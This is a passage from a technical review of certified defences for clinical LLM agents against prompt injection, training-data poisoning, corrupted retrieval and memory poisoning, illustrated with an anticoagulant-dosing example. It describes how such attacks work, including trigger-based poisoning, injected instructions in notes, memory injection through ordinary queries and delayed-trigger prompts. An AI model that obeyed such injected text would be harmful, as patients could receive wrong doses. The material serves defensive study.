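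For inputs that combine text and images, Delattre and colleagues replace text tokens at random, add Gaussian noise to the image, and rank all pairs of noisy text and noisy image by how much more likely the attack makes them. A single cut-off in this ranking defines the worst-case detector. The Gaussian noise breaks ties between text copies, so a simple numerical search can find the cut-off. The proof makes no assumption about the detector.

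The tests used 400 internet memes that a safety model judged unsafe, though it judged the words and picture harmless separately. On 100 of these, where at least one method gave a non-trivial certificate, the joint method covered an average suffix of 3.07 tokens, compared with 3.26 for text noise alone. With one suffix token allowed, it also covered an image radius of 3.76, compared with 3.99 for image noise alone. When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average number of tokens covered fell from 1.02 to 0.33.

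These radii also depend on the threshold of 0.0046%. With σ = 1, an image that the detector flags in half its noisy copies gets a radius of 3.9, whereas under a majority vote it would get zero. The full calculation, with 10,000 noisy copies, took about 500 seconds per example on one H100 GPU.

*Certifying Robustness Large Language Models via Discrete-Continuous Randomized Smoothing* adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of a random subset of tokens. The certificate covers attacks that stay within limits on both the number of altered tokens and how far their embeddings move, so a swap between close neighbours uses less of the attacker's allowance than a swap between unrelated words. To handle suffixes, the method pads every prompt to a fixed length with dummy tokens, so an added suffix replaces padding.

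The finer measure would help with synonyms and spelling variants. But it may also treat "1.1" and "1.6" as close, so the certificate for a drug order could cover changes that should alter the dose.

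## Guarantees that do not depend on adding noise to the prompt

Randomised smoothing hides or changes parts of a text, such as a referral note, and any of those parts may be needed to choose the right dose. Four other methods leave the note unchanged. Shard voting trains many models on separate portions of the training data and combines their outputs by vote. Document isolation has the model answer from each retrieved document separately. Domain certification compares every answer with what a small, purely medical language model would write. Risk calibration measures how often the finished system produces harmful text and calculates an upper limit on the true rate. Of these, only domain certification gives a worst-case guarantee against an altered referral note, and that guarantee doesn't cover whether the dose is right.

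### Voting among models trained on separate data

Shard voting protects against data poisoning. The developer divides the training records into non-overlapping shards and trains a separate model on each. All the models then answer the same prompt, and the system returns the most common answer. An altered record can affect only the model trained on its shard, and the proof assumes the worst case, that one altered record lets the attacker control that model's vote. The proof does not require the original data to be clean.

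The idea comes from Deep Partition Aggregation, a 2020 defence for classifiers. Ghitu and Wicker extended it to generated text with Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), which also calculates how many records an attacker must alter to force a particular output.

Suppose 101 models vote on the anticoagulant order. Seventy choose apixaban 5 mg, 20 choose 2.5 mg and 11 choose 50 mg. An attacker who alters 25 well-chosen records can move 25 votes from 5 mg to 2.5 mg, leaving both with 45. If a tie counts as a loss, the certificate therefore covers up to 24 altered records. In general, each moved vote cuts the lead by two, so the leading answer is safe from k altered records if its lead is at least 2k + 1.

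Forcing the tenfold overdose takes more votes. The attacker has to move 30, because after 29 moves 50 mg has 40 votes and 5 mg still has 41. The number of votes needed to change the order at all corresponds to stability (the order doesn't change), and the number needed to force the overdose corresponds to validity (the order is never a specified harmful one). The two numbers differ far more when the vote is close. If the models split 45, 40 and 16 between 5 mg, 2.5 mg and 50 mg, three altered records are enough to turn 5 mg into 2.5 mg, but it takes 18 to bring 50 mg level with the leader. The attacker has to take votes from 5 mg until it is level with 2.5 mg, and then from both.

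For longer answers, the models can vote on one token at a time, and the weakest token again sets the limit for the whole answer. Ghitu and Wicker tested this on three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 20 shards of human preference data, which developers use to make models helpful and harmless. A run-off between the two leading tokens gave the best results. It certified about eight tokens against one altered record, but only about one token against nine altered records.

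Validity, the guarantee that the models could not be made to continue a given harmful answer, lasted longer, for an average of 20 to 25 tokens with one altered record and 8 to 9 tokens with nine. The test was strict because it assumed at each token that the model had already written the harmful answer up to that point. A version that certifies 100 prompts together reached at least 21 tokens with nine altered records. This gain depends on assuming that the attacker has to spread the altered records over many prompts, so it does little to protect a single patient whom the attacker has singled out.

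Voting on five-token phrases reduces the computation needed to certify validity. Later phrases were more robust than earlier ones, partly because the models began giving stock refusals, which count as valid even when they are unhelpful.

### Certifying tool calls

Voting works better for tool calls than for prose, because an agent chooses from a fixed set of tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each. The median certificate guaranteed the same tool choice with up to 249 training records altered, or 0.5% of the data. The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. When the ensemble chooses the wrong tool, a certificate guarantees only that it would make the same choice within that limit.

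The median of 249 should be checked before anyone relies on it. The paper's formula for TPA gives the target's final number of votes, which is 41 in the first example above. To get the number of altered records, a developer has to subtract the target's 11 initial votes. If the experiments used the formula as printed, the budgets are too high wherever the target already had votes. For example, a split of 300 to 200 among 500 models would get a budget of 250, although 50 altered records could produce a tie. The median of 249 is right only if the models were nearly unanimous.

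Voting requires running all 500 models for every answer. Running them one after another on a single GPU raised the time per answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds, though enough GPUs working in parallel would bring it back to 0.3 seconds. Ghitu and Wicker also tried fine-tuning only the last three layers of each model, so that the models could share the rest. This was about six times faster, but the median budget fell to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

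Shard voting also reduced the success of real poisoning attacks. Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the preference data so that the phrase "What do you think?" made a model mention a chosen topic, such as Tesla. The three most successful attacks worked 40% to 49% of the time on a single model and less than 6% of the time on the ensemble. No certificate covers this result, because altering 10% of the data puts poisoned records in practically every shard. The comparison also somewhat favours the ensemble, because each of its 20 models trained for 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, and so had less time to learn the trigger.

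### How many poisoned records an attacker needs

A certified budget is useful only if it exceeds the number of samples an attacker could poison. Abtahi (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, reviewed 41 security studies and concluded that 100 to 500 poisoned samples are enough to compromise a health-care model, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. The number needed hardly depends on the size of the training set. Abtahi attributes this to models learning a trigger through repeated exposure. Over three to five passes through the data, 250 poisoned samples give 750 to 1,250 exposures, however much clean data there is.

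The tool-call budget of 249 falls within this range, while the budgets of one to nine records for longer text are far below it. The table shows how many shards a developer needs to withstand a given number of altered records, even if the models vote unanimously.

| Altered records to withstand | Shards needed | Records per shard, from 5,000 | Records per shard, from 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201 | 25 | 249 |
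| 250 | 501 | 10 | 100 |
| 500 | 1,001 | 5 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 2.5 | 25 |

The last row corresponds to the 1,000 poisoned notes in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. The column for 5,000 records is more realistic for a single hospital. In one of Abtahi's hypothetical scenarios, an insider inserts 100 to 200 poisoned examples into the 1,000 to 5,000 that a hospital uses to adapt a model. To withstand 200 poisoned examples, the hospital would need 401 models, each trained on at most a dozen examples, hardly enough to teach a model local prescribing practice.

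The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because the attacks Abtahi reviewed targeted models trained on all the data at once. If 250 poisoned records were spread over 500 shards, most models would get one or none, and few would be trained on the trigger often enough to learn it. The certificate has to treat a single poisoned record as enough to corrupt a model, so an ordinary attack would probably fail well before it used up the certified budget. Abtahi's figures also come from laboratory benchmarks, many not medical, and the review's eight attack scenarios are invented.

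In another respect the comparison is too optimistic, because all the shard models start from the same base model and the guarantee covers only the data added afterwards. If someone had poisoned the base model at the vendor, every shard model would inherit the fault and the vote could be unanimously wrong. Shard voting also does not protect against an altered referral note, since all the models read the same note.

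### Answering from each document separately

Many agents look up documents and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). One false document among them can mislead the model. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) reports the effect of altering passages given to an 8-billion-parameter model that checked factual claims. One altered passage fooled the model in 35.7% of cases, two in 54.0% and three in 72.0%.

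RobustRAG (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*) limits the damage a false document can do by having the model answer the question from each document separately and then combining the answers. A false document can contain anything, including instructions to the model, but it can affect only one of the answers being combined.

If the question has fixed options, the agent can choose the option that the most retrieved documents support. Suppose it retrieves ten documents about the dose of apixaban for a patient who meets one of the label's criteria. An attacker who inserts a false document pushes out the lowest-ranked one, so nine genuine documents remain. If six of them support 5 mg and three support 2.5 mg, the false document can raise the count for 2.5 mg only to four. False documents cannot change the answer if the lead among the remaining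 genuine documents exceeds the number of false ones.

That rule works in a test, where the researchers know which documents are honest, but a hospital with ten documents doesn't know whether one is false. Replacing a false document with an honest one could take a vote from the leader and give it to the runner-up, so the lead among all ten has to exceed twice the number of false documents. A vote of seven to three would be enough to show that one false document had not changed the result, but six to four would not.

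For answers in free text, Xiang and colleagues offer two ways of combining them:

- Keyword aggregation extracts the key terms from each answer and counts how many answers contain each term. It then gives the model only the common terms and asks the question again. With ten answers and the settings used for short questions, a term has to appear in at least two. "50 mg" would be dropped if it appeared only in the false document. The attacker could still decide whether a term from a single honest document, such as "2.5 mg", reaches the final prompt, so the certification procedure runs the model on every possible combination of such terms and records the worst result.
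- Decoding aggregation works on one token at a time. It adds up the probabilities that the model gives to each next token when it reads each document. A false document can change the gap between two tokens by at most 1, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. If the gap is too small, the model can fall back on the token it would write without any documents.

The table gives results for two models with 7 billion parameters, each reading ten passages from a web search. Certified accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly no matter what an attacker writes in one inserted passage.

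| Type of question | Accuracy without attack (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, current affairs | 78–81 | 69–71 |
| Short answer, current affairs | 61–71 | 31–38 |
| Short answer, general knowledge | 53–62 | 26–36 |

Having fixed options to choose from roughly doubles certified accuracy on current affairs, which is another reason to reduce an order to drug, dose and frequency before voting. Certified accuracy falls as more passages are false and reaches zero when five of the ten are. In tests with real attacks, injected instructions succeeded between 66% and 100% of the time against ordinary retrieval and at most 15% of the time against RobustRAG. RobustRAG took only 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary retrieval because each of its ten runs reads a single passage.

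None of these questions was medical, and the method suits some clinical documents much better than others. Guidelines and drug references repeat one another, so it is reasonable to assume that most of them have not been tampered with. A patient's own records don't repeat one another in this way, so if only one old discharge letter mentions a bleed, nine other documents will outvote it or the keyword filter will drop it.

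The dose also depends on facts from several places. The age might be in the referral note, the weight in a nursing record and the creatinine in a laboratory report, so no single document can answer the question. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that a single passage can answer, and suggest splitting harder ones into parts. An agent could look up each value separately and calculate the dose from the results. Putting several documents in each group also helps the model combine facts, but leaves fewer groups to vote. In one test, groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss of accuracy but weakened the guarantee.

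Later methods avoid running the model once per document, but they guarantee less. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) discards documents that shift a second model's internal state in an unusual direction. This provably removes every false document if false documents are in the minority and are far enough from the others in that model's representation, but nobody can check the second condition for a live question.

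*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) limits how far false documents can move a combined embedding of the retrieved text. It does not limit how far the answer can change, and an edit that reverses the meaning of a passage, such as deleting a "no", may barely change the embedding. The paper is also inconsistent about whether clean and false passages must be clearly separated, stating in one place that they need not be and in another that the argument relies on their separation.

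### Keeping answers inside the medical domain

Domain certification places a limit on the probability of an off-topic answer that holds for every possible prompt. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give the example of a health chatbot that an attacker tricks into helping with tax fraud. Their method, VALID, adds a small guide model trained only on text from the permitted domain. It works in four steps:

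1. The main model L writes an answer y, of N tokens, to the prompt x.
2. The guide model G calculates how likely it would be to write y, without seeing the prompt.
3. The system accepts the answer if L(y | x) is at most 2ᵏᴺ times G(y), where k sets how strict the check is.
4. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to T times in total, and then the system abstains.

The probability that the whole system produces the text y is therefore limited for every prompt x:

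P(y | x) ≤ T · 2ᵏᴺ · G(y)

The right-hand side doesn't contain the prompt, so no choice of prompt can raise it. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, k is 5 and the system makes one attempt. If the answer is about tax fraud, the guide might give each token a probability of about 1 in 1,000. G(y) is then about 2⁻²⁰⁰, and the limit is 2¹⁰⁰ · 2⁻²⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻³⁰. For an ordinary medical answer, the guide might give each token a probability of 1 in 8. The limit is then 2⁴⁰, which is more than 1 and so does not restrict the answer.

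Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 as the main model. The guide had 184 million parameters and was trained on about 200,000 questions and answers based on medical research papers. The forbidden domain was general questions on subjects such as geography. The table shows the score on PubMedQA, a benchmark of biomedical research questions, at two limits on the probability of each forbidden text.

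| Limit on each forbidden text | PubMedQA score (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7 |

At the limit of 10⁻⁵, the system wrongly rejected 15% of medical answers. The benchmark scores combine two separate tests. In the first, the main model answered the questions in the usual way. In the second, VALID either accepted or rejected the correct written answer from the dataset. The scores therefore don't measure how well the combined system writes its own answers.

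The limit applies to each exact text, not to all forbidden texts together. If 100,000 different wordings of the same bad advice each have a probability of up to 10⁻⁵, their total could reach 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can add up the limits over a whole domain, and instead check the worst case in a sample of forbidden texts. They overlook this problem in their example of a safe setting, a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one forbidden answer a year. That limit is about right for one specific text, but a set of 1,000 would need a limit around 1,000 times lower.

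An answer can also be on topic but wrong. The guide does not take the question as input, so it cannot account for which patient the answer is for. "Take 5 mg twice daily" is ordinary medical text whether or not the dose suits the patient. Emde and colleagues give the example of "Once a year", which is a sensible answer about filing tax returns but bad advice about showering.

The guide also does not reliably detect a dangerous dose. In the 20-token example, suppose it gives "5" a probability of 1 in 4 and "50" a probability of 1 in 128. Replacing "5" with "50" lowers the calculated limit from 2⁴⁰ to 2³⁵, which is still far above 1, so the tenfold overdose passes as easily as the right dose.

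The method could keep a patient chatbot on medical topics, whatever instructions an attacker hides in the prompt. For draft orders, a simpler check gives a stronger guarantee. Software can reject any order that is not on the hospital's list of permitted drugs and doses, so the probability that an order for apixaban 50 mg gets through is exactly zero, whatever the note contains. The list would include both 5 mg and 2.5 mg, so the agent would still have to choose between them.

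### An upper limit on average risk

For a statistical risk bound, the developer tests the finished system on a sample of prompts and calculates how high the true rate of harm could be. The other three methods instead prove what an attacker cannot do. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) combines a statistical risk bound with a method for removing harmful statements while the model is still generating text.

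A guardrail model, trained to recognise unsafe text, checks the answer after each claim, usually a sentence. If it flags the new claim, the system deletes that claim and the main model writes another. If the main model gets stuck, the system disturbs its stored internal state to push it towards a different continuation. In tests on harmful requests, this took under 5 seconds per answer when the guardrail reused its earlier calculations. Writing ten complete answers and choosing the safest took over 40 seconds and left more risk.

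To calculate the bound, the developer runs the system on a set of calibration prompts and scores the answers. The formula works for any average score, and if no answer is harmful, it gives the same result as a clinician's spot check of altered notes. For example, if none of 300 referral notes leads to a harmful draft, the average risk is below 1%, with 95% confidence. Kang and colleagues state their theorem as a limit on the risk of an output, but the proof covers only the average risk over prompts like those in the calibration set. In their tests on two sets of harmful requests with attack strings added, the measured average stayed below the chosen limit of 10% at every setting.

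The guardrail both selects which claims to delete and supplies the risk score. If it doesn't detect a wrong dose, it lets the dose through and scores the answer as safe. A hospital could avoid this by having clinicians score the calibration answers, so that the bound would apply to harm as they judge it.

The method also assumes that once a claim is unsafe, nothing written later can make the answer safe. This assumption often fails in clinical text. For example, "Start apixaban 5 mg twice daily" may be unsafe alone but correct when the next sentence adds "once the scan has ruled out a bleed".

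Rewriting flagged claims does not generally give the same mix of answers as discarding every unsafe answer and starting again, although Kang and colleagues claim that it does. Suppose half of all drafts begin by recommending immediate treatment and half by asking for a blood test, and that 10% of continuations are safe after the first opening and 90% after the second. Discarding unsafe drafts would leave 10% of answers recommending immediate treatment, but rewriting only the latest claim leaves 50%. The system therefore keeps more of the openings that tend to lead to unsafe answers. The risk bound still holds because it comes from testing the system as it actually runs.

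### Average risk and the worst case

A limit on the average rate of harmful drafts can still leave the risk concentrated in one group of patients. If a hospital processes 10,000 notes a year, a 1% limit allows 100 harmful drafts, and all of them could concern patients with mechanical heart valves. A worst-case certificate, by contrast, applies to one input and holds for every attack within its stated bounds.

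The average risk can also change as soon as attackers change their methods. Suppose the true risk on ordinary notes is 1%, and an attacker then puts a hidden instruction that works 80% of the time into 5% of the notes. The overall risk becomes 0.95 · 1% + 0.05 · 80%, or about 5%. The old calculation was correct only for notes without this attack. Kang and colleagues accept that new attack strategies may break their guarantee. Adding known attacks to the calibration set helps only until someone invents another, so the hospital would have to keep testing.

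A worst-case certificate stays valid when new attacks appear, because it covers every attack within its limits, including those nobody has thought of. But it doesn't cover attacks outside those limits or ordinary mistakes. A risk bound does include ordinary mistakes, which may cause most of the harm when an agent reads thousands of honest notes for every malicious one.

| Method | What the attacker may alter | Guarantee | Cost |
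|---|---|---|---|
| Shard voting, Ghitu and Wicker | A limited number of fine-tuning records | The output stays the same, or is never a specified harmful one | Hundreds of models; 150 seconds per tool call on one GPU, compared with 0.3 |
| Separate documents, Xiang and colleagues | A limited number of retrieved documents, in any way | The answer stays correct if enough honest documents support it | 1.2 to 3.7 times the running time; difficulty combining facts from several documents |
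| Domain certification, Emde and colleagues | The whole prompt | Each off-topic text has a low probability | A small extra model; 15% of medical answers wrongly rejected at a limit of 10⁻⁵ |
| Risk bound, Kang and colleagues | Only what the calibration prompts already represent | The average risk stays below a limit, with stated confidence | Under 5 seconds per answer; new calibration whenever prompts or attacks change |

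## Protecting an agent that retrieves records and places orders

So far, the agent in the running example has read one note and written one answer. A hospital agent would take several steps to reach the same order. It might extract the reason for the referral, find the patient's record, decide which results it needs, read the blood tests, read the medication list, look up the dosing rule, review what it stored from earlier cases, choose a dose, check for interactions and fill in the order. That makes ten model calls, and most of them read text that an earlier step wrote or fetched.

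*A Survey on the Unique Security of Autonomous and Collaborative LLM Agents* (2026) lists reasons such a chain is hard to defend: the model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text, stored memories carry errors from one task to the next, and cooperating agents accept each other's messages without checking them.

### Certifying each step

A certificate for one step covers only changes to that step's input, and a small change early in the chain can become a large one later. Suppose an attacker changes one digit of the patient number in the referral note. The agent then opens another patient's record, and almost every word the later steps read is different. A certificate for two altered words in the blood test report does not cover replacing the whole report with another patient's.

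When one step writes prose, the agent can lose its end-to-end guarantee even if that step makes no mistake. The step's certificate may guarantee that a summary reports atrial fibrillation and no bleeding, but an attack could still change 60 words of the summary, and the next step's certificate may cover changes to only two.

If the developer certifies all ten steps, each with an error probability of 0.001, they can be at least 99% confident that all ten certificates are correct. But the certificates don't give a certified radius for the whole chain, because each radius is measured in edits to a different text.

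The certificates combine, for the same reason that certificates for single tokens do, if each step passes on only its certified value, such as a diagnosis code or a dose. But later steps then lose any information that these values leave out.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) bounds a different quantity, the probability that a whole conversation stays safe. If each turn is at least 95% likely to be safe whatever the attacker does, the conversation is guaranteed to be at least 60% likely to stay safe over ten turns and 36% over 20. Grouping similar states of the conversation improves the guarantee, but only from 12% to 24% in the paper's own 20-turn example.

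The paper also replaces p, the worst-case probability per turn, with a "persistence" probability β. This would improve the bound only if β were larger than p, which the paper's definitions rule out. Persistence requires the conversation to stay safe and also keep most of its safety margin, so the probability of staying safe is at least β. Any gain must come from using a pessimistic estimate of p. Liu and colleagues also estimate β by sampling, so its value is not proven.

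### Voting on the final order

The alternative is to treat the whole agent as one function that takes a note and returns an order. The smoothing theorem applies to any base model, including one made of ten model calls with database lookups between them. The developer makes 1,000 noisy copies of the note, runs the complete agent on each and counts how often each final order appears.

| | Certify each step | Vote on the final order |
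|---|---|---|
| Model calls, with 1,000 copies | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Confidence | At least 99% that all ten certificates are correct | At least 99.9% |
| Permitted attack | A few edits to each step's input, considered separately | A few edits to the note |
| Certified result | Ten intermediate outputs | The order |

Retrieval makes smoothing more practical. When the agent had only the note, random deletion usually hid the age, weight or creatinine, so the agent could not work out the dose. It can now retrieve those values from the hospital's records, which the noise does not alter. The referral system must supply the patient's identity, because an agent that sees only a fifth of the note would rarely find the right record.

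Suppose the noise deletes each token with 80% probability, and 12 of the note's 100 tokens point to atrial fibrillation. At least one of the 12 survives in 93% of copies. If the agent orders apixaban 5 mg twice daily in 930 of 1,000 runs, the lower confidence bound on that share is about 0.90, and the certificate covers any two token insertions, deletions or replacements. But in 16% of copies, the note's "no bleeding" loses "no" and keeps "bleeding", and a careful agent would then withhold the order. That reduces the share of runs in which the agent orders apixaban to about 78%, and the certificate then covers only one token change.

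The agent must also be consistent from run to run. If only 620 of 1,000 runs gave the same order, the certificate would cover no edits. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on pairs of questions about hospital records. The questions in each pair differed in a single condition, and the record supported only one of them. Proprietary and large open models correctly handled an average of 62.2% of the supported questions, but only 37.9% of the unsupported ones, where they had to decline and show why.

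Training on such pairs raised one 14-billion-parameter model's score from 12.1% to 70.4% on supported questions and from 5.9% to 62.6% on unsupported ones. The pairs resemble entries on the change list because one altered fact changes the correct response, although the study involved no attacker.

Taking a vote across runs of the whole agent requires tools without side effects, because 1,000 runs could otherwise place 1,000 orders. Every run must start from the same copy of the records and memory without changing either, and the hospital then submits the winning order once. Making ten thousand calls is also slow, especially if the agent reads long records.

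The environment also must not react to the attacker. If the agent consults a website that the attacker controls, the attacker can change the page as well as the note, and the certificate no longer applies. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) allows for an attacker who reacts at each step. The agent adds Gaussian noise to every observation, and the certificate covers the agent's total reward, even if individual actions change. The tests used simple tasks such as the video game Pong. For prescribing, a guarantee on the total would be too weak, because many correct orders could offset one overdose.

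*Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) applies smoothing inside the chain. Each agent smooths the positions its neighbours report, then smooths its own decision. No published study appears to have smoothed a clinical agent end to end, from incoming note to final order.

### What an order form certifies

A fixed form with fields for drug, dose, route and frequency gives the vote a finite set of answers. With three routes added to the six anticoagulants, eight doses and five schedules from the earlier example, there would be at most 720 possible orders, plus the option to hold the order for a doctor. Every field must be a menu, because a comment box would bring back free text, and a pharmacist might act on a comment that was not included in the vote.

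The certificate covers only the fields on the form, so the rationale and any warnings stay uncertified. The vote also doesn't reveal orders that the agent never proposed, such as a repeat kidney test. The developer can make the agent decide explicitly about some things it might otherwise omit by adding compulsory questions, such as "Stop any current drug?", although each question may split the vote further.

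Allergies should be among those questions. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tests agents in simulated workplaces, including medical ones. For an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, it reports an attack success rate of 16.6% across the medical tasks, but 60% on those where the harm was ignoring an allergy.

### Attacks on stored memory

An attacker can also manipulate an agent through the past cases it stores. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that needs only an ordinary user account. The attacker asks the agent questions that contain a false instruction. The agent stores these exchanges and later retrieves them as examples when someone else asks about the same patient.

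Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tested this attack on an agent that answers questions about hospital patients by writing database queries. They used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, and also took attack prompts from a second intensive-care database. All staff share the agent's memory. The attacker claimed that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number, and a legitimate user then asked how long the first patient's last intensive-care stay had been. The attack succeeded if the agent looked up the wrong patient.

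| Memory before the attack | Entries retrieved | GPT-4o-mini fooled | Llama 3.1 8B fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six legitimate entries | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six legitimate entries | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six legitimate entries | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Two of the six legitimate entries concerned the same patient. The agent retrieved the entries with the fewest character differences from the new question. Those two legitimate entries often matched it better than the attacker's entries, which also contained the second patient's number. Raising the number of attacker's entries from two to four made little difference. Retrieving more entries helped the attacker, because the poisoned ones then reached the model more often.

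Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be hard to carry out in a hospital with a large store of legitimate entries. That is too reassuring for a newly referred patient, because the only entries that mention that patient's number might be the attacker's. An attacker could also imitate the expected question more closely. The experiment tested 50 wordings of the attack on one pair of patients and one question. Some of the reported percentages, such as 52.94%, cannot come from 50 attempts.

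The defences gave each candidate memory a trust score based on signs of attack, the safety of the generated code and whether the answer was correct. With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, they were too strict and rejected all 23 candidates, leaving the memory empty. They were too lenient with Gemini 2.0 Flash, accepting 82 of 151 candidates, of which 54 were poisoned. All 82 had perfect scores, so filtering at retrieval would not have removed any of the poisoned ones.

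The 54 poisoned entries contained instructions marked "Knowledge:", which was on the defence's list of warning signs. The scoring could also compare answers with the dataset's correct answers, which a working hospital would not have. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking any claim that a patient's number has changed against a database that the agent cannot alter. A hospital could apply this check strictly and never take a patient's identity from the agent's memory.

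The attacker may not even need an account. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes attacks through tool inputs that an agent saves in normal operation, and a referral letter could carry such an attack. *A-MemGuard* warns that an agent may also store a corrupted result as a precedent for later cases, which can spread the error.

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) protects an agent's memory with signatures and voting. The server signs every entry that arrives through the proper route, and the agent ignores unsigned ones. In tests on company knowledge bases, this cut the success rate of attacks using unsigned entries from 93–100% to zero. But a signature shows only how an entry arrived, so the server also signs false statements sent from a real user's account.

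To defend against signed but false entries, the system retrieves 20 memories, runs the model five times, each time on a random five of them, and takes a vote. If one of the 20 is poisoned, the formula used for masked tokens gives a 75% chance that a sample doesn't contain it. The attacker needs the entry to appear in at least three of the five samples, which has a probability of 10.4%, and Sharma measured a success rate of 8.0%. The probability rises to 40% with two poisoned entries and 68% with three. Running the agent 1,000 times would cut the probability for two entries to below 0.1%, but with three, 60% of samples would contain at least one, so the attacker could still win the vote. The calculation also assumes that the attacker needs a majority. Sharma's judge has three possible verdicts, so if the clean runs disagree, two votes out of five could be enough for a tie.

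Sharma also argues that no filter can certify a memory from its content alone, because an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant entry that contains a false claim. This holds for any filter that accepts ordinary clinical statements, but not for one that rejects everything, as the one with GPT-4o-mini did.

### Training models to ignore instructions in data

Even a three-token instruction in the referral note is longer than the two tokens certified in the example above. The vote might still produce the right order, because all three tokens survive in fewer than 1% of copies, but the proof must cover the case where a single surviving token is enough to change the order. Developers rely on training to defend against longer instructions.

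StruQ, an early method, puts untrusted text in a separate type of message and fine-tunes the model on examples with injected instructions, using the correct answers as targets. *SecAlign* (2024) trains on pairs of answers instead. For a note x′ with an injected instruction, s is the answer to the user's request and h the answer to the injected instruction. The loss is:

L = −ln σ( β · [ ln( π(s | x′) / π₀(s | x′) ) − ln( π(h | x′) / π₀(h | x′) ) ] )

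Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model's probability of s relative to h increases over the original's. SecAlign reduced the success rate of optimised attacks to less than a quarter of StruQ's. But *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) points out that the low rates for both methods came mainly from tests with one injected sentence, "Print exactly Hacked!"

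Meta-SecAlign applies the method to newer open models meant for agents. SecPO, the adversarial training method of Chen and colleagues, evaluates the frozen model in this loss on the clean note x instead of on x′. Suppose the original model gives s a probability of 1% and h a probability of 90% on the attacked note, but gives s 50% and h one in a million on the clean note. With β = 0.1, SecPO's first update for this example is 1.7 times as large as SecAlign's. The two updates are almost the same when the injection barely affects the original model, so SecPO gives more weight to examples where the injection has a large effect.

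The training examples contained no multi-step tasks, but the protection carried over to agents. The table gives attack success rates, in per cent, for a 27-billion-parameter model. AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, travel and messaging tasks.

| Test | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9 | 2.2 | 0.0 |
| AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts per case | 81.3 | 78.8 | 8.8 |
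| DTap, fixed attacks | 50.8 | 45.9 | 7.6 |
| DTap, attacker's aim close to the user's task | 58.8 | 55.1 | 12.3 |

The model's scores on ordinary tasks stayed about the same. Most of the successful attacks that Chen and colleagues examined presented the extra action as a necessary part of the task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTap attacks, the agent also completed the user's real task, so the user might not notice anything wrong.

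The method assumes that untrusted text has already been identified and that the agent should ignore every instruction in it. A referral letter is harder to classify because it is written to request something. The agent should act on "please start anticoagulation" but ignore "also order ibuprofen" in the same letter. Chen and colleagues consider it an open problem to make an agent follow only the instructions that fit the user's request. They also expect future attacks to give false information without any instructions, which this training does not address.

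A low attack rate can also result from the test format. *Heads of Security* (2026) reran Meta-SecAlign in the text format behind a reported attack rate of 0.5% and found that 90–95% of its outputs were invalid, so the agent could hardly carry out any action, harmful or useful. With proper tool calls, attacks succeeded in 5% of cases against Meta-SecAlign and 16% against the undefended model.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) tested instructions that tell the agent to wait for a later message, such as "thanks", before acting. Meta-SecAlign never acted on these instructions when they arrived, but it did in 11.8% of cases once the user sent the trigger. By then, the instruction was part of the conversation history and the new message came from a trusted user. *RAISED* (2026) reports that training one model for longer with a related version of SecAlign made attacks less successful but also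 reduced the model's general abilities.

### Tests on medical systems

Meta-SecAlign gave little protection in tests on medical exam questions. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, took 591 questions and added a passage to each that argued for a wrong answer. They used eight kinds of attack, two that gave instructions and six that tried to persuade. They tested a single model and MDAgents, in which several copies of a model can discuss a case. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.3 70B.

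| System | Defence | Attack success | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | None | 52.2 | 83.2 |
| Single model | Meta-SecAlign | 48.9 | 76.5 |
| Single model | Check against findings | 5.6 | 82.9 |
| MDAgents | None | 60.9 | 81.4 |
| MDAgents | Meta-SecAlign | 54.7 | 61.9 |
| MDAgents | Check against findings | 7.4 | 81.2 |

A false note citing expert consensus contains no instruction for the model to ignore, which probably explains much of the result. Discussion among the agents did not help, because they had all read the same passage. But when Sakib and colleagues asked the models that had followed a passage to compare it with the patient's findings, the models rejected it 84–89% of the time.

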